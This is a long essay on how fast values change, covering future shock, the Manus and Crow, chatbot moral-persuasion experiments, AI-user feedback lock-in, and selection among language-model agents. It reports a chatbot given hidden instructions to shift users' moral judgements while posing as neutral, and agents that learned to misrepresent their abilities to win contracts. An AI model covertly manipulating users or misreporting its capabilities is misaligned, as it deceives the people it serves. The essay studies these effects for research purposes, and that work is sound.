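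Rahe and a colleague then tested whether the score could predict illness. They gave a questionnaire to 3,000 men on three US Navy cruisers before a six-month voyage and checked the ships' medical records afterward. The 10 percent of men who had been through the most change had one and a half to two times as much illness as the 10 percent who had been through the least. Toffler concluded that change harms people physically, and that a society that keeps accelerating could subject millions of people to more change than they can bear.

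### How well the evidence has held up

Later research confirmed a link between life events and illness but found it weak. In a 1976 review in *Science*, Judith Rabkin and Elmer Struening found that the correlations were typically below 0.3. A correlation of 0.3 means that differences in life events account for 9% of the variation in illness. Even part of that may reflect illness causing the reported changes, because the Navy questionnaire asked about changes in sleeping and eating habits, which can be early signs of an illness as well as causes of one.

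The finding most damaging to Toffler contradicts his claim that good and bad changes have similar effects. In 1975, Amiram Vinokur and Melvin Selzer separated the two and found that undesirable events were associated with distress, while desirable ones mostly were not. Toffler cited a Swedish experiment in which a comedy film raised office workers' stress hormones much as frightening films did, but a rise in adrenalin for one evening does not show that pleasant changes make people ill.

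Toffler also cited a London study of 4,486 widowers, which found that their death rate rose by about 40% in the first six months after their wives died. He suggested that the cause might be the many adjustments a widower has to make, rather than grief. The study could not separate the effects of change from those of loss, because every man in it had experienced both.

Better experiments have since shown that stress can affect health. In 1991 Sheldon Cohen and colleagues gave 394 healthy volunteers nose drops containing cold viruses. Colds developed in 27% of the least stressed volunteers and 47% of the most stressed. But the stress score counted only events that the volunteers themselves considered bad, so the result is evidence of harm only from unwelcome change.

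Toffler's conclusion also goes beyond these studies. Divorce and bereavement happen to one person while the neighbours' lives go on as before. When a whole society changes its norms, everyone has to adjust together, which might be easier because people can share the strain, or harder because nobody has a settled life from which to help the others. Half a century after Toffler's article, *Future Shock Revisited* (APF Compass, 2015) judged that people had turned out more resilient than he forecast, but acknowledged that a case could be made for either view.

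### Rosa: several changes in one life

The German sociologist Hartmut Rosa made the idea of acceleration clearer by measuring it against the human generation. In *Social Acceleration* (published in German in 2005), he argues that the basic structures of family and work in early modern Europe usually outlasted the people in them, so a son could take over both his father's farm and his father's way of running it. From the nineteenth century, these structures changed about once a generation, as each generation chose its own occupations and founded its own families, usually for life. Since about 1970, he thinks, they have changed several times within a life, as people go through a series of jobs and partners.

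Rosa draws on the philosopher Hermann Lübbe's idea that the present is the period in which past experience remains a reliable guide to what will happen next. By this definition, the present shrinks as change accelerates. If it becomes shorter than a generation, parents can no longer assume that what they learned when young will help their children.

Rosa's thesis is more accurate about the direction of change than about its steadiness. The American divorce rate has fallen since about 1980, and the typical American worker has been with their current employer for about four years, much as in the early 1980s. *Future Shock* (1974), a short essay in the computer scientist John McCarthy's files at Stanford, claims that technology changed daily life much faster between 1890 and 1920 than in the thirty years before the essay. It attributes much of the stress of the early 1970s to rapid social and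 political change, which people mistook for an effect of technology.

Values also seem to change more slowly than jobs, since most of the attitudes that Kiley and Vaisey examined showed little or no lasting change. Most people in rich countries have therefore never had to replace most of their values in mid-life. People in two much smaller societies, the Manus and the Crow, came closer to doing so.

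### The Manus

The Manus are a fishing people of the Admiralty Islands, north of New Guinea. In 1928, when the American anthropologist Margaret Mead first lived among them, they built their houses on stilts over a lagoon and competed hard in trade. They believed that the ghost of a dead relative guarded each household and punished its members' misdeeds with illness.

During the Second World War the Japanese drove out the islands' Australian rulers, and the Americans then drove out the Japanese. About a million American troops passed through a base on the islands, which had some 14,000 inhabitants. The troops had enormous supplies, and the islanders found them more generous and democratic than the white people they had known before the war.

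In 1946 a local leader, Paliau Maloat, began a reform movement that soon had about 5,000 members. Communities that had been hostile to each other moved into shared villages on land and modelled them on the American camps. They replaced competitive trade with cooperation, gave men and women more freedom in their dealings with each other, and abandoned the old religion for a creed based on Christianity. They also set up their own councils, but colonial officials called these premature and jailed Paliau more than once.

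Mead returned in 1953 and reported in *New Lives for Old* (1956) that the Manus had remade their society by choice and were doing well. She thought the completeness of the change had helped them. The parts of a way of life support one another, so people who adopt only some parts of a new one have to live with parts that do not fit together. In Ogburn's terms, changing every part at once keeps any of them from lagging. Mead thought that people who want to adopt a new technology or a new kind of economy will find it easier if they also change their houses, clothes and food.

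This is the opposite of Popper's piecemeal reform, but Mead was trying to solve a different problem, the strain on people of living half in one culture and half in another. Wholesale change may reduce that strain, but it may also be harder to learn from.

The British anthropologist Peter Worsley made the first detailed criticism in *Margaret Mead* (1957). He accepted that the change happened but disputed Mead's interpretation of it. She called the case unique, although similar movements had appeared in the Solomon Islands and elsewhere in Melanesia. She promised to show what in the Manus had made the change possible, then conceded that they would probably never have fundamentally changed their culture without a change in the outside world. Worsley thought the case had few lessons for other places, because few societies will ever receive some seventy foreign soldiers for every inhabitant.

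Critics also dispute how deliberate the change was. In 1947 a prophecy spread that God and the ancestors would transform the world within days. Village after village put everything aside to wait for a life without hard work, illness, pain or death (Smith 2025, *The Paliau Movement*). The promised transformation never came, and the Manus called the episode "the Noise". Mead treated it as an anomaly beside Paliau's steady reforms, but Worsley noticed that late in her book she credited its followers' fervour with making it possible for everyone to accept the new pattern.

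Michael French Smith wrote his account after decades of work with Theodore Schwartz, who went to Manus with Mead in 1953 and continued his research until 1995. Schwartz's research showed that hopes of a miracle ran through the whole movement and were probably essential to Paliau's success as a leader. Smith (2021) writes in *'Cargo Cults', Chance, and Conspiracy* that Schwartz spent 1953 and 1954 among people engaged in "an intense millenarian effort". *Like Fire* (Schwartz and Smith, 2021) follows the movement to the present. Paliau, once a secular reformer and politician, came to present himself as a Melanesian Jesus, and the movement survives as Wind Nation, which now works entirely towards a miraculous transformation.

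Worsley offers reasons for movements like the Noise that don't depend on future shock, though a believer in future shock could take the Noise as a symptom of it. Europeans seemed to receive goods in return for pieces of paper, while islanders worked long hours for small wages. One foreign government after another came and went for no reason the islanders could see. People in that position might hope for a miracle even if their own customs had hardly changed.

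Mead also reached her verdict very early. She returned seven years after the movement began, so no child born under the new order was older than seven. She could see that adults had adopted the new norms and seemed to be managing, but she could not know how people who had grown up only with those norms would turn out.

### The Crow

The Crow of the northern Great Plains lived by hunting buffalo and fought the Sioux and other neighbours for hunting grounds. An 1851 treaty with the United States recognised more than 30 million acres as theirs, and an 1868 treaty left them about 8 million. By the mid-1880s the buffalo had gone, the government had ended warfare between tribes, and the Crow had settled on a reservation. Plenty Coups, their last great chief, told his life story to the writer Frank Linderman in the 1920s. He said that when the buffalo went away, his people's hearts fell to the ground,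 and "after this nothing happened". He would say little about the reservation years.

In *Radical Hope* (2006), the philosopher Jonathan Lear asks what would have to be true for Plenty Coups to have meant this literally. His answer depends on what bravery meant to the Crow. A warrior won honour by counting coup, for instance by touching an armed enemy with a stick before harming him. In battle he might plant his coup-stick in the ground as a sign that he would retreat no further. These acts had their meaning within a life of hunting and war. Once that life had ended, a man could still ride up to a Sioux and hit him with a stick, but he would no longer be counting coup.

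Lear argues that nothing a Crow did would count as one of these acts any more. This is a stronger claim than saying that the government banned them, because people can defy a ban, and defiance can be brave. Old banknotes are a rough comparison. When the state that issued them has disappeared, their owner can still hand them across a counter but cannot pay with them. In 1887 a young Crow named Wraps His Tail returned from a successful raid for Blackfeet horses. A generation earlier he would have won honour, but the government's agent tried to have him arrested, and he died in the confrontation that followed.

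The loss also spread to ordinary acts. Cooking a meal had once helped prepare the family for hunting and war, but now it only kept them alive. Pretty Shield, a Crow medicine woman, told Linderman that she was trying to live a life she did not understand. Parents had also lost the standard by which they had raised their sons, because a boy could no longer grow up to be brave in the old sense, however much he wanted to.

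Lear does not claim to know what Plenty Coups had in mind. The chief may have been depressed, or may have thought his later years not worth telling. A great deal did happen to him in the ordinary sense. He farmed, kept a store and travelled to Washington to defend Crow land. The historian Frederick Hoxie shows in *Parading Through History* (1995) that the Crow built new political institutions on the reservation. This is evidence against the idea that Crow life stopped, but it is compatible with Lear's narrower point that some of the concepts the Crow had used to judge a life no longer applied.

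If Lear is right about the Crow, it is hard to judge a new norm by whether people who held the old one would reject it on reflection. A Crow warrior of 1850 could learn every fact about reservation life and still be unable to judge most of it by his own standards. He could say that it contained no honour, but not whether a rancher or a schoolteacher was living well by the standards open to them. The test works best when a society changes only some of its values and can judge the result by the rest.

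The Crow had time to prepare. When Plenty Coups was about nine, in the late 1850s, he dreamed that the buffalo vanished and that a storm felled every tree in a forest except the home of the chickadee, a bird that learns by listening to others. The elders took the dream to mean that white people would take over the country and that the Crow should survive by learning from them. The Crow allied with the United States against the Sioux and kept part of their own country. About 25 years of warning helped them decide what to do, but not what courage would mean once the buffalo were gone. Lear calls their attitude radical hope, a hope for a good life that they could not yet describe.

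Some of what the Crow had lost took much longer to return. Around 1875 they stopped holding their sun dance, in which men sought visions of revenge on their enemies. In 1941 they took up a version learned from the Shoshone, with prayers for health and family instead of revenge.

### Pace, choice and dispossession

The two cases differ in almost every respect that might explain the outcome.

| | Manus | Crow |
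|---|---|---|
| Main period of change | about ten years, from the war to 1953 | about thirty years, to the mid-1880s |
| Who directed it | mostly the islanders, against official resistance | mostly the US government |
| Territory | kept their fishing grounds | lost most of their land, and the buffalo |
| New way of life | one they had seen and wanted to copy | farming and schooling under government agents |
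| Basis for the verdict | Mead's visits in 1928 and 1953 | the memories of people who had lived through it |

Pace is the one factor that conflicts with Toffler's view, because the Manus changed faster than the Crow and seem to have fared better. Even allowing for the critics' corrections, the Manus kept their communities together and took up the new life with enthusiasm. This one case casts doubt on the claim that fast change does severe damage whatever its content, though the Manus might have done better with more time.

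The cases cannot show which of the other differences mattered most, because choice, territory and an attractive model all favoured the Manus. The evidence for each case is also very different. Mead was looking for hope and recorded a movement near its start, while Plenty Coups was an old man looking back over forty years of loss. An interviewer who visited the Crow in the 1940s, when they were reviving the sun dance, might have heard a more hopeful story.

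Having an example to copy may matter more in AI-driven change than it did for these societies. The Manus could see the camps, the food and the soldiers' behaviour before they rebuilt their villages. The first society to go through a compressed century would have no example to copy, even if its members chose every step themselves.

Comparing many communities with a similar history is a better way to isolate the effect of control. In 1998, the psychologists Michael Chandler and Christopher Lalonde compared nearly 200 First Nations communities in British Columbia, all of which had been colonised. They checked each community for six signs that it was regaining control of its affairs and culture, such as running its own schools or health services. Over five years, communities with none of the six signs had a youth suicide rate of about 138 per 100,000 a year, while those with all six had no youth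 suicides. Many of the communities were small, so chance may account for part of the gap, and healthier communities may find it easier to win control.

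## Chatbots that change people's moral views

The Manus could see whose way of life they were copying, but someone who asks a chatbot for advice may not know that its developer has told it to push users in a certain direction. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a push could change moral judgements within five minutes.

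### The Hong Kong experiment

The researchers recruited 53 young adults at the University of Hong Kong. The participants read eight short descriptions of fairly mild wrongs, such as a manager who promotes a relative despite her poor performance or a player who passes the ball only to his friends. They rated each act's immorality from 1 to 9 and said how much punishment it deserved. They then talked with a chatbot for five minutes and rated the same act again. Forty-seven gave a third rating 14 to 16 days later.

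In four of the eight conversations, the chatbot discussed the act and had hidden instructions to change the participant's rating of it. It argued for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5, and chose a direction at random if it was exactly 5. The instructions described the chatbot as an ethics coach "with neutral position" and told it never to reveal which way it was pushing. In the four control conversations, a second chatbot talked about harmless topics, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs.

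| Average immorality rating | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Control (47 people) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

Teng and colleagues report immediate effects of 0.83 for leniency and 1.58 for strictness in Cohen's *d*, the average change divided by a standard deviation. Values above 0.8 conventionally count as large. But dividing the same changes by the ordinary spread of the ratings gives smaller effects, about 0.58 and 0.95. Teng and colleagues also report that the effects grew over the two weeks, but the second and third ratings did not differ significantly. Punishment ratings shifted slightly at first, but there was no overall effect on them two weeks later.

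Participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, and the researchers inferred from this that participants had not noticed the attempt to influence them. This evidence is indirect, because a participant could have noticed that one chatbot was arguing for leniency and still liked it as much as the one that talked about cats.

### How much judgements change without persuasion

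People's moral judgements also vary when nobody is trying to change them. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the choices over three to five sessions. On average, people changed their answer to the same question 6–20% of the time, and more often when the choice was hard. Some seemed to have simplified how they decided, while others seemed to vary at random.

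Random variation in the Hong Kong experiment might not cancel out across many people, as it usually does, because the first rating determined which way the chatbot pushed. Suppose people's settled views of an act vary around 5 with a standard deviation of 1.5, and each rating varies around the person's settled view with a standard deviation of 1. People who first give an 8 then have an average settled view of about 7.1, because many of them happened to rate high that day. Their next rating will be about 0.9 points lower on average even if nobody talks to them, which is more than the chatbot's whole leniency effect.

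Teng and colleagues checked for this effect, called regression to the mean, by also splitting the control ratings into high and low. Right after the conversation, the high ratings that the chatbot had argued against fell but the high control ratings did not, so the immediate effect is probably real. Two weeks later, the high control ratings had fallen too. A lasting effect would mean that the ratings the chatbot argued against fell further than the control ratings between the first rating and the third. The check compares only the second rating with the third, so the lasting effect on leniency is less certain than the immediate one.

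The control conversations also gave participants no reason to think about the act, whereas the moral chatbot asked them to explain their ratings and consider other perspectives. Five minutes of such thought might have moderated some judgements even if the chatbot had not tried to change them.

### Replications and limits

Researchers can control for regression to the mean by randomly assigning people to chatbots that push in different directions. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, did this with two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, one that reasoned from moral rules and one from consequences. The 124 participants judged 20 moral dilemmas alone, discussed them with one of the chatbots a week later, and judged them alone again after another two weeks.

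Each group moved towards its chatbot's principles and was still closer to them two weeks later. By then, the difference between the groups had shrunk from 0.90 to 0.53 standard deviations in attachment to rules, and from 0.98 to 0.73 in concern for consequences. Participants judged the same dilemmas every time, so some may have remembered their answers without changing their moral outlook.

In a second experiment, with 274 Americans, the rule-based chatbot seemed to strengthen people's attachment to rules and thereby make them warier of new policies on subjects such as abortion and vaccination. The chatbot that reasoned from consequences also changed people's moral scores, but this had no significant effect on their views of any of the 11 policies, so a change in how people judge dilemmas need not change their political views.

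Some other experiments found effects from much weaker pushes. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that framing a question about the US defence budget in terms of particular values changed people's spending choices. *AI's hidden bias* (Yale University, 2026) describes a study in which chatbots' ordinary summaries of historical events shifted readers' opinions, although nobody had told the chatbots to persuade. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the shifts were subtle and occurred even when the summaries were accurate.

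*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, an experiment with 1,968 people, found that GPT-4 could make people hold their political attitudes less strongly but not more strongly. If this result generalizes, chatbots may be better at weakening people's convictions than at committing them to a new norm.

People may follow a chatbot's moral advice because its reasons convince them or because they defer to it. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, found signs of deference. Advice on everyday dilemmas was equally persuasive whether people thought it came from AI or a human philosopher, although they trusted the philosopher more. Advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with none, though absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive. Where people defer in this way, the change in their views is closer to value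 drift than to deliberation.

### AI against expert persuaders

The experiments on political persuasion are much larger than those on moral judgement. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in almost 19,000 conversations. In most, the persuader argued by text for one of ten British policy positions, and the other person rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after.

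AI raised agreement with a position by about 13 points more than a control conversation did. Elite debaters, including four world champions, raised it by 8.3 points, and ordinary people by 4.7. Among people who had opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24–34% after talking with humans, depending on the group. When people could give away part of a £1 bonus, AI also persuaded them to give over three times as much to Save the Children as professional fundraisers did.

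AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made AI write short messages at human speed, it did no better than debaters given extra coaching. These limits also cut the number of checkable claims AI made per conversation from about 37 to 12. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people could barely tell them apart. This is asymmetric acceleration within a single conversation, because AI can produce claims much faster than a person can check them.

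The effects faded, however. In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who answered, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. Neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

### How small effects could add up

A small effect can still matter if a system has enough users. OpenAI claimed 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. If one in a thousand of them changed their mind about a norm, that would be 1.2 million people.

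Chatbots could also push everyone's moral views in the same direction. If 1,000 human advisers each move their listeners by one point in a random direction, most of the pushes cancel out, and the average view typically shifts by only about 0.03 points. A single chatbot that moves everyone one point in the same direction shifts the average by a full point.

Repeated conversations could make up for fading. If AI's effect fades at a constant rate, the drop from 12.9 to 1.9 points over about ten months implies that it halves about every three and a half months. At that rate, a conversation that moves someone by just 0.1 points would be negligible on its own, but one a week would eventually keep them about 2.3 points from where they started. This assumes that the effects of separate conversations add up, which Hackenburg and colleagues regard as an open question.

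### The lock-in hypothesis

Chatbots learn from text that people write and from the answers people prefer, and people in turn pick up views from chatbots. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that this feedback loop could entrench false beliefs or harmful values.

Their mathematical model has *N* participants, one AI system and *N* − 1 users, who try to estimate an unknown quantity:

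1. Each user gathers evidence and forms a belief.
2. The AI learns the users' beliefs and combines them, giving each user's belief a weight of *λ*₁.
3. Each user hears the combined belief and gives it a weight of *λ*₂, where 1 means trusting it as much as their own.
4. Users treat the AI as an independent source, although it is partly repeating what they told it. They therefore count their own evidence again, and the AI learns from the result.

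In the simplest version, a user thinks a claim is twice as likely to be true as false. The AI learns this and repeats it, and the user takes the repetition as confirmation, so the odds rise from 2:1 to 4:1. After another round they are 8:1, even though there is no new evidence for the claim.

Qiu and colleagues prove that everyone eventually settles on a false answer if

(*N* − 1) × *λ*₁ × *λ*₂ > 1.

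Otherwise, new evidence outweighs the echo and everyone reaches the truth. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough for lock-in. A billion users would not necessarily meet the condition, because people give each individual less weight in a larger group, and an AI system might too. If the AI gives its users a combined weight of *c*, the condition becomes *c* × *λ*₂ > 1, regardless of the number of users. The risk then depends on how much training relies on users' opinions and how much users trust the resulting AI.

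The model leaves out fact-checking and conversations between people, both of which could weaken the loop. It also assumes a correct answer that evidence can reveal. In moral disagreements, such evidence may not exist or may take decades to appear, as with a norm about children.

The paper also reports simulations in which a language model played 100 people who repeatedly consulted an AI authority on disputed topics. Opinions converged near one extreme on all four topics. But the researchers had told the simulated people how much to trust the authority, so the result shows only that repeated consultation could have this effect.

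Their real-world data came from 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models over a year. The researchers measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in what users wrote. This variety fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. On the main measure, the trend turned downward after each of three model updates, as the hypothesis predicts. When the researchers followed heavy users individually, all six estimates of the updates' effect were negative, but only two were statistically significant.

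The results are suggestive at best, as the authors acknowledge. People's messages to a chatbot depend on what they want help with, so the messages could become less varied even if people's values did not. Something else may also have changed around the time of the updates.

### Reasons for doubt

The effects in the political experiments faded strongly, which weakens the case that chatbots can quickly cause lasting changes in values. Most of the fading happened more than two weeks after the conversations, and neither study of moral judgement followed participants for longer than that. Researchers also paid people to have these conversations, which typically lasted 14 minutes in the policy experiments. Outside a study, people who dislike a chatbot's arguments can end the conversation.

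Users can also choose among competing chatbots. If the chatbots push users in different directions, the effects may partly cancel out, as they do with human advisers. People might choose chatbots that agree with them, which would entrench their values more than change them. But competition would do little to protect against a bias that all the chatbots had learned from similar text.

Hanson believes that argument is a weak cause of value change, and he may be right. In the American debate over same-sex marriage, contact with gay friends and relatives seems to have mattered more than any new argument. Chatbots might therefore change values more by altering how people work and whom they spend time with than by anything they write about morality. However, Landes and colleagues' findings suggest that chatbots can influence people without good arguments, so the weakness of argument is only partly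 reassuring.

A chatbot can also help people reflect by asking for reasons, pointing out who is affected and presenting the other side. Developers are building AI tools for group deliberation with similar aims. Some participants in Hong Kong may have changed a rating because they noticed something they had overlooked, and they might endorse the change after learning about the hidden instructions, but the experiment did not test this.

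### What long-run measurement would settle it

None of these experiments measured adoption time for a value that spreads through chatbots. Individual judgements changed within minutes, but the longest follow-up was about ten months, far too short to show how people fare under a new norm. Correction time is also uncertain, because a developer can replace a biased model overnight but users who have adopted its values may keep them.

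A better test would randomly assign volunteers to chatbots with different moral leanings and have them use these chatbots for ordinary tasks for several years. Researchers would first measure each person's values several times to learn how much those values normally vary. Later, they would ask about issues that participants had never discussed with the chatbots, and observe behaviour such as donations. At the end, they would explain the manipulation and ask participants whether they still endorsed their new views.

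Such a trial is feasible. If attitudes on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25, a trial with about 2,450 people per group would have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference. Qiu and colleagues suggest that AI companies could run randomised trials on their own chatbots, and that outside researchers could use a browser extension that alters chatbots' answers.

Randomising individuals would miss any influence that participants had on their friends, so some trials would have to randomise whole communities. To test the feedback loop, developers would also need to train otherwise identical models with and without text from people whom earlier models had influenced. All of this takes time, and the chatbots in a five-year trial would be obsolete long before the results arrived. In the conversations that Qiu and colleagues studied, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 went through three versions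 in one year.

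## Populations of AI agents that can be copied

An AI system's generation time is the interval between a model and its successor. Three versions in one year is a short generation time compared with that of people, who are born an average of about 28 years after their parents. Natural selection acts when some members of a population leave more offspring than others. Its effects build up over generations, so a population with short generations can change much sooner than one with long ones.

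### From generations to years

Breeders of plants and animals predict the effect of selection with the breeder's equation:

*R* = *h*² × *S*

*S* is the gap between the average of the chosen parents and the average of the whole population. The heritability, *h*², is the share of that gap that the offspring inherit. *R* is the resulting shift in the population's average in one generation, so dividing *R* by the generation time in years gives the change per year.

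Suppose that caution varies along a bell curve and that only the most cautious 70% of a population reproduce. Those who reproduce are, on average, about 0.5 standard deviations more cautious than the whole population. If the heritability of caution (*h*²) is 0.4, the next generation will be 0.2 standard deviations more cautious on average.

| Generation time | Change per year, in standard deviations | Time to shift by one standard deviation |
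|---|---|---|
| 28 years | 0.007 | 140 years |
| Four months | 0.6 | 20 months |
| One week | 10 | 5 weeks |

After a year of weekly generations, selection would make the average agent far more cautious than any member of the original population, but only if something keeps producing new variants.

The equation was made for genes, but people get most of their values from other people, including people their own age. American opinion on same-sex marriage changed mainly because adults changed their minds. A 28-year generation therefore limits the speed of genetic change and cohort replacement, but not of cultural change as a whole. Human culture is a better comparison than human genes for judging how fast AI agents might change.

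### Why exact copies do not change

A developer can copy an AI system exactly in minutes. Exact copying does not by itself change a population's values. If all agents are identical, the ones that reproduce are no different from the rest, so *S* is zero and therefore *R* is too. If a company copies a model a million times, every copy has the same values, which is closer to lock-in than to drift.

If a developer starts with ten variants and copies them exactly, selection can raise the average only to the level of the best one, typically about 1.5 standard deviations above the starting average. The population stops changing once that variant has replaced the others.

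Further change requires new differences between agents. Retraining creates them, but it is slow and expensive. Copies of one model also diverge if they keep separate memories of what they have done. The easiest way to create differences is to rewrite an agent's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each task. Writing a new prompt takes seconds, so prompts can change much faster than once a week, while most retraining takes longer than that.

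### How fast human culture changes

Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, compared 573 rates of change in features of human technologies, such as arrowhead length and pot thickness, with 503 rates of change in animal bodies. He measured both in darwins. One darwin is a change by a factor of *e*, about 2.7, in a million years. Each rate is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the later size to the earlier one, divided by the time between them in millions of years.

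| Interval between measurements | Animals | Technologies |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 14,707 darwins (a change of 1.5%) | 21,989 darwins (2.2%) |
| 1,000 years | 61 darwins (6%) | 349 darwins (42%) |

Technologies changed faster than animals at both intervals, even when Perreault calculated the rates per generation. He concludes that culture lets people adapt over periods in which normally only short-lived species can evolve.

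Both rates fall steeply as the interval grows, because many changes reverse and others reach limits. A rate measured over a short interval may therefore not hold over a long one. An arrowhead that grew by 2.2% every year for 1,000 years would end up billions of times its original length. The same caution applies to the table of generation times, since a population of agents that shifts by 0.2 standard deviations in one week will not necessarily shift by ten standard deviations in a year.

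According to Scientific American's *Pop Culture's Rate of Change May Mirror Organic Evolution*, Ben Lambert, Armand Leroi and colleagues (2020) tracked traits of 17,094 American hit songs, 2,210 car models, 2,203 novels and 170,577 medical articles. These changed about as fast as Darwin's finches and other animals that biologists had studied because they expected to see them evolve. The team used haldanes, which measure change in standard deviations per generation, as the worked example does. Perreault had avoided this unit because archaeologists often do not report standard deviations and because nobody knows how long a cultural generation is. Leroi thinks people overestimate the pace of culture because they notice novelties, many of which later fade or, like loud guitars, go out of fashion and come back.

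The two studies used different methods and different animals, so their results do not strictly contradict each other. The pace of culture may also be rising. The study *Five decades of US, UK, German and Dutch music charts* concludes that cultural processes are accelerating.

None of this research measured values, and Perreault doubts that his results extend to social norms. Few human values have changed as quickly as attitudes to same-sex marriage, and the polls on it allow a rough estimate of the speed. If attitudes follow a bell curve and people support same-sex marriage when their attitude lies above a fixed point, the rise in support from 11.6% in 1988 to 49% in 2012 corresponds to a shift of about 1.2 standard deviations, or 0.05 a year. That is seven times the rate for the population with 28-year generations in the table and about 1/200 of the rate for the one with weekly generations.

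### Agents under selection

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) report an early experiment on selection among language models, which tested whether agents would learn to cooperate. Twelve agents played a game in which one agent decides how much of its resources to give to another, and the recipient gets twice that amount. Everyone gains if everyone gives, but each agent does better by keeping what it has. Donors could see how recipients had behaved towards others. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived, and six new agents wrote their strategies after reading those of the survivors. The experiment ran for ten generations.

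Agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned the most, followed by those built on Gemini 1.5 Flash. The Claude agents also developed increasingly intricate ways to punish agents that did not give, while agents built on GPT-4o became more distrustful over the generations. All three models are long out of date, so the ranking is mostly of historical interest. The results still suggest that the same selection rule can push different models in opposite directions, though they also varied between runs with the same model.

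Selection may not have caused these changes. If a model tends to make each new strategy slightly more generous than the ones it has read, generosity will rise even if survival is random. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) addressed this problem by adding a group without selection.

In one experiment, 20 agents received the same multiplication and subtraction problem in each of 25 rounds. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. Agents earned money for every answer. In one market they paid a fine for wrong answers, and in another they paid for every token, the unit of text that a model writes. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a reworded copy of a successful agent's prompt. In the neutral group, two randomly chosen agents were replaced each round, and randomly chosen agents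 supplied the new prompts.

| Average of ten runs | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, last round | Tokens per answer, last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 160 |
| No selection | 38% | 67% | 383 |

Charging for tokens severely reduced accuracy, although the market put no price on accuracy. Agents that wrote less also reasoned less, so selecting for short answers indirectly favored wrong ones. The surviving prompts contained phrases such as "Silence is mandatory". The agents could not have planned this, because nobody had told them about the charges and they had no memory and received no feedback.

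The token market also changed quickly. Each run replaced about 49 agents, so the population turned over only about two and a half times. In eight of the ten runs, every agent at the end descended from a single founder. Rewording may explain some of the improvement in the market with fines, because accuracy seems to have risen without selection too, but it can't explain the collapse in the token market.

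The experiment is deliberately simple and involves arithmetic, which is far from ethics. Pilgrim and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Ying and colleagues that examines something closer to a moral trait. Agents that competed for contracts and revised their own instructions came to misrepresent their abilities, which won them more contracts. They changed through self-revision rather than selection between agents, so the change did not require a new generation.

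### Naming conventions and committed minorities

Agents can also come to share a norm without any selection. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), 24 agents played a naming game. In each interaction, two agents chosen at random each picked a letter from a list of ten. They gained points if the letters matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent had a memory of only its last five interactions and had no information that it belonged to a larger group.

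With three of the four models tested, the whole group settled on one letter by about the fifteenth round. Groups of 200 took about as long. If agents resemble people in this respect, how quickly they adopt a convention depends on how often they interact, and they can interact thousands of times a day.

The groups also developed preferences that their members lacked. When the only choices were Q and M, a new agent running on Llama 3.1 chose each about equally often, so a developer who tested the agents one at a time would have found no bias. By its third interaction, however, an agent chose M 56% of the time, because it reacted slightly differently to the same pattern of successes and failures depending on which letter was involved. Each agent then met others that already leaned towards M, and the tendency grew.

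Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the other letter, to see how many it would take to overturn a settled convention. In a similar experiment with people, the threshold was about 25%. Among AI agents, it ranged from 2% (a single agent in a group of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. Some groups running on Llama 3.1 abandoned the weaker letter without any added agents.

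A Chinese family could safely give up footbinding only if enough other families did too, and this took centuries to arrange. If 2% of a population were enough to change a convention, harmful conventions like this one would be easy to escape, but one faulty or hostile agent could also change what all the others do.

### Moltbook

Laboratory groups are small, but in January 2026 a much larger population of agents appeared on Moltbook, a discussion site modelled on Reddit and intended only for AI agents. More than 150,000 registered within three days. Posts seemed to show agents founding a religion around crustaceans, inventing a private language and declaring humanity obsolete. If agents had done this on their own, their values would have changed much faster than in any case considered so far.

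*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million agents claimed by the site Moltbook, and that a security flaw let people post as any agent. Li estimated how much of the activity people directed from the timing of each agent's posts. The agents' software wakes them at regular intervals, usually every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post regularly, while an owner who tells it to post will disturb the rhythm. Li divided the standard deviation of the time between an agent's posts by the average time, and counted a score below 0.5 as autonomous and one above 1 as influenced by people.

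Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% scored as autonomous, 54.8% scored as influenced by people, and the rest were unclear. Li also traced six of the phenomena that had spread widely in the press and on social media, and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent.

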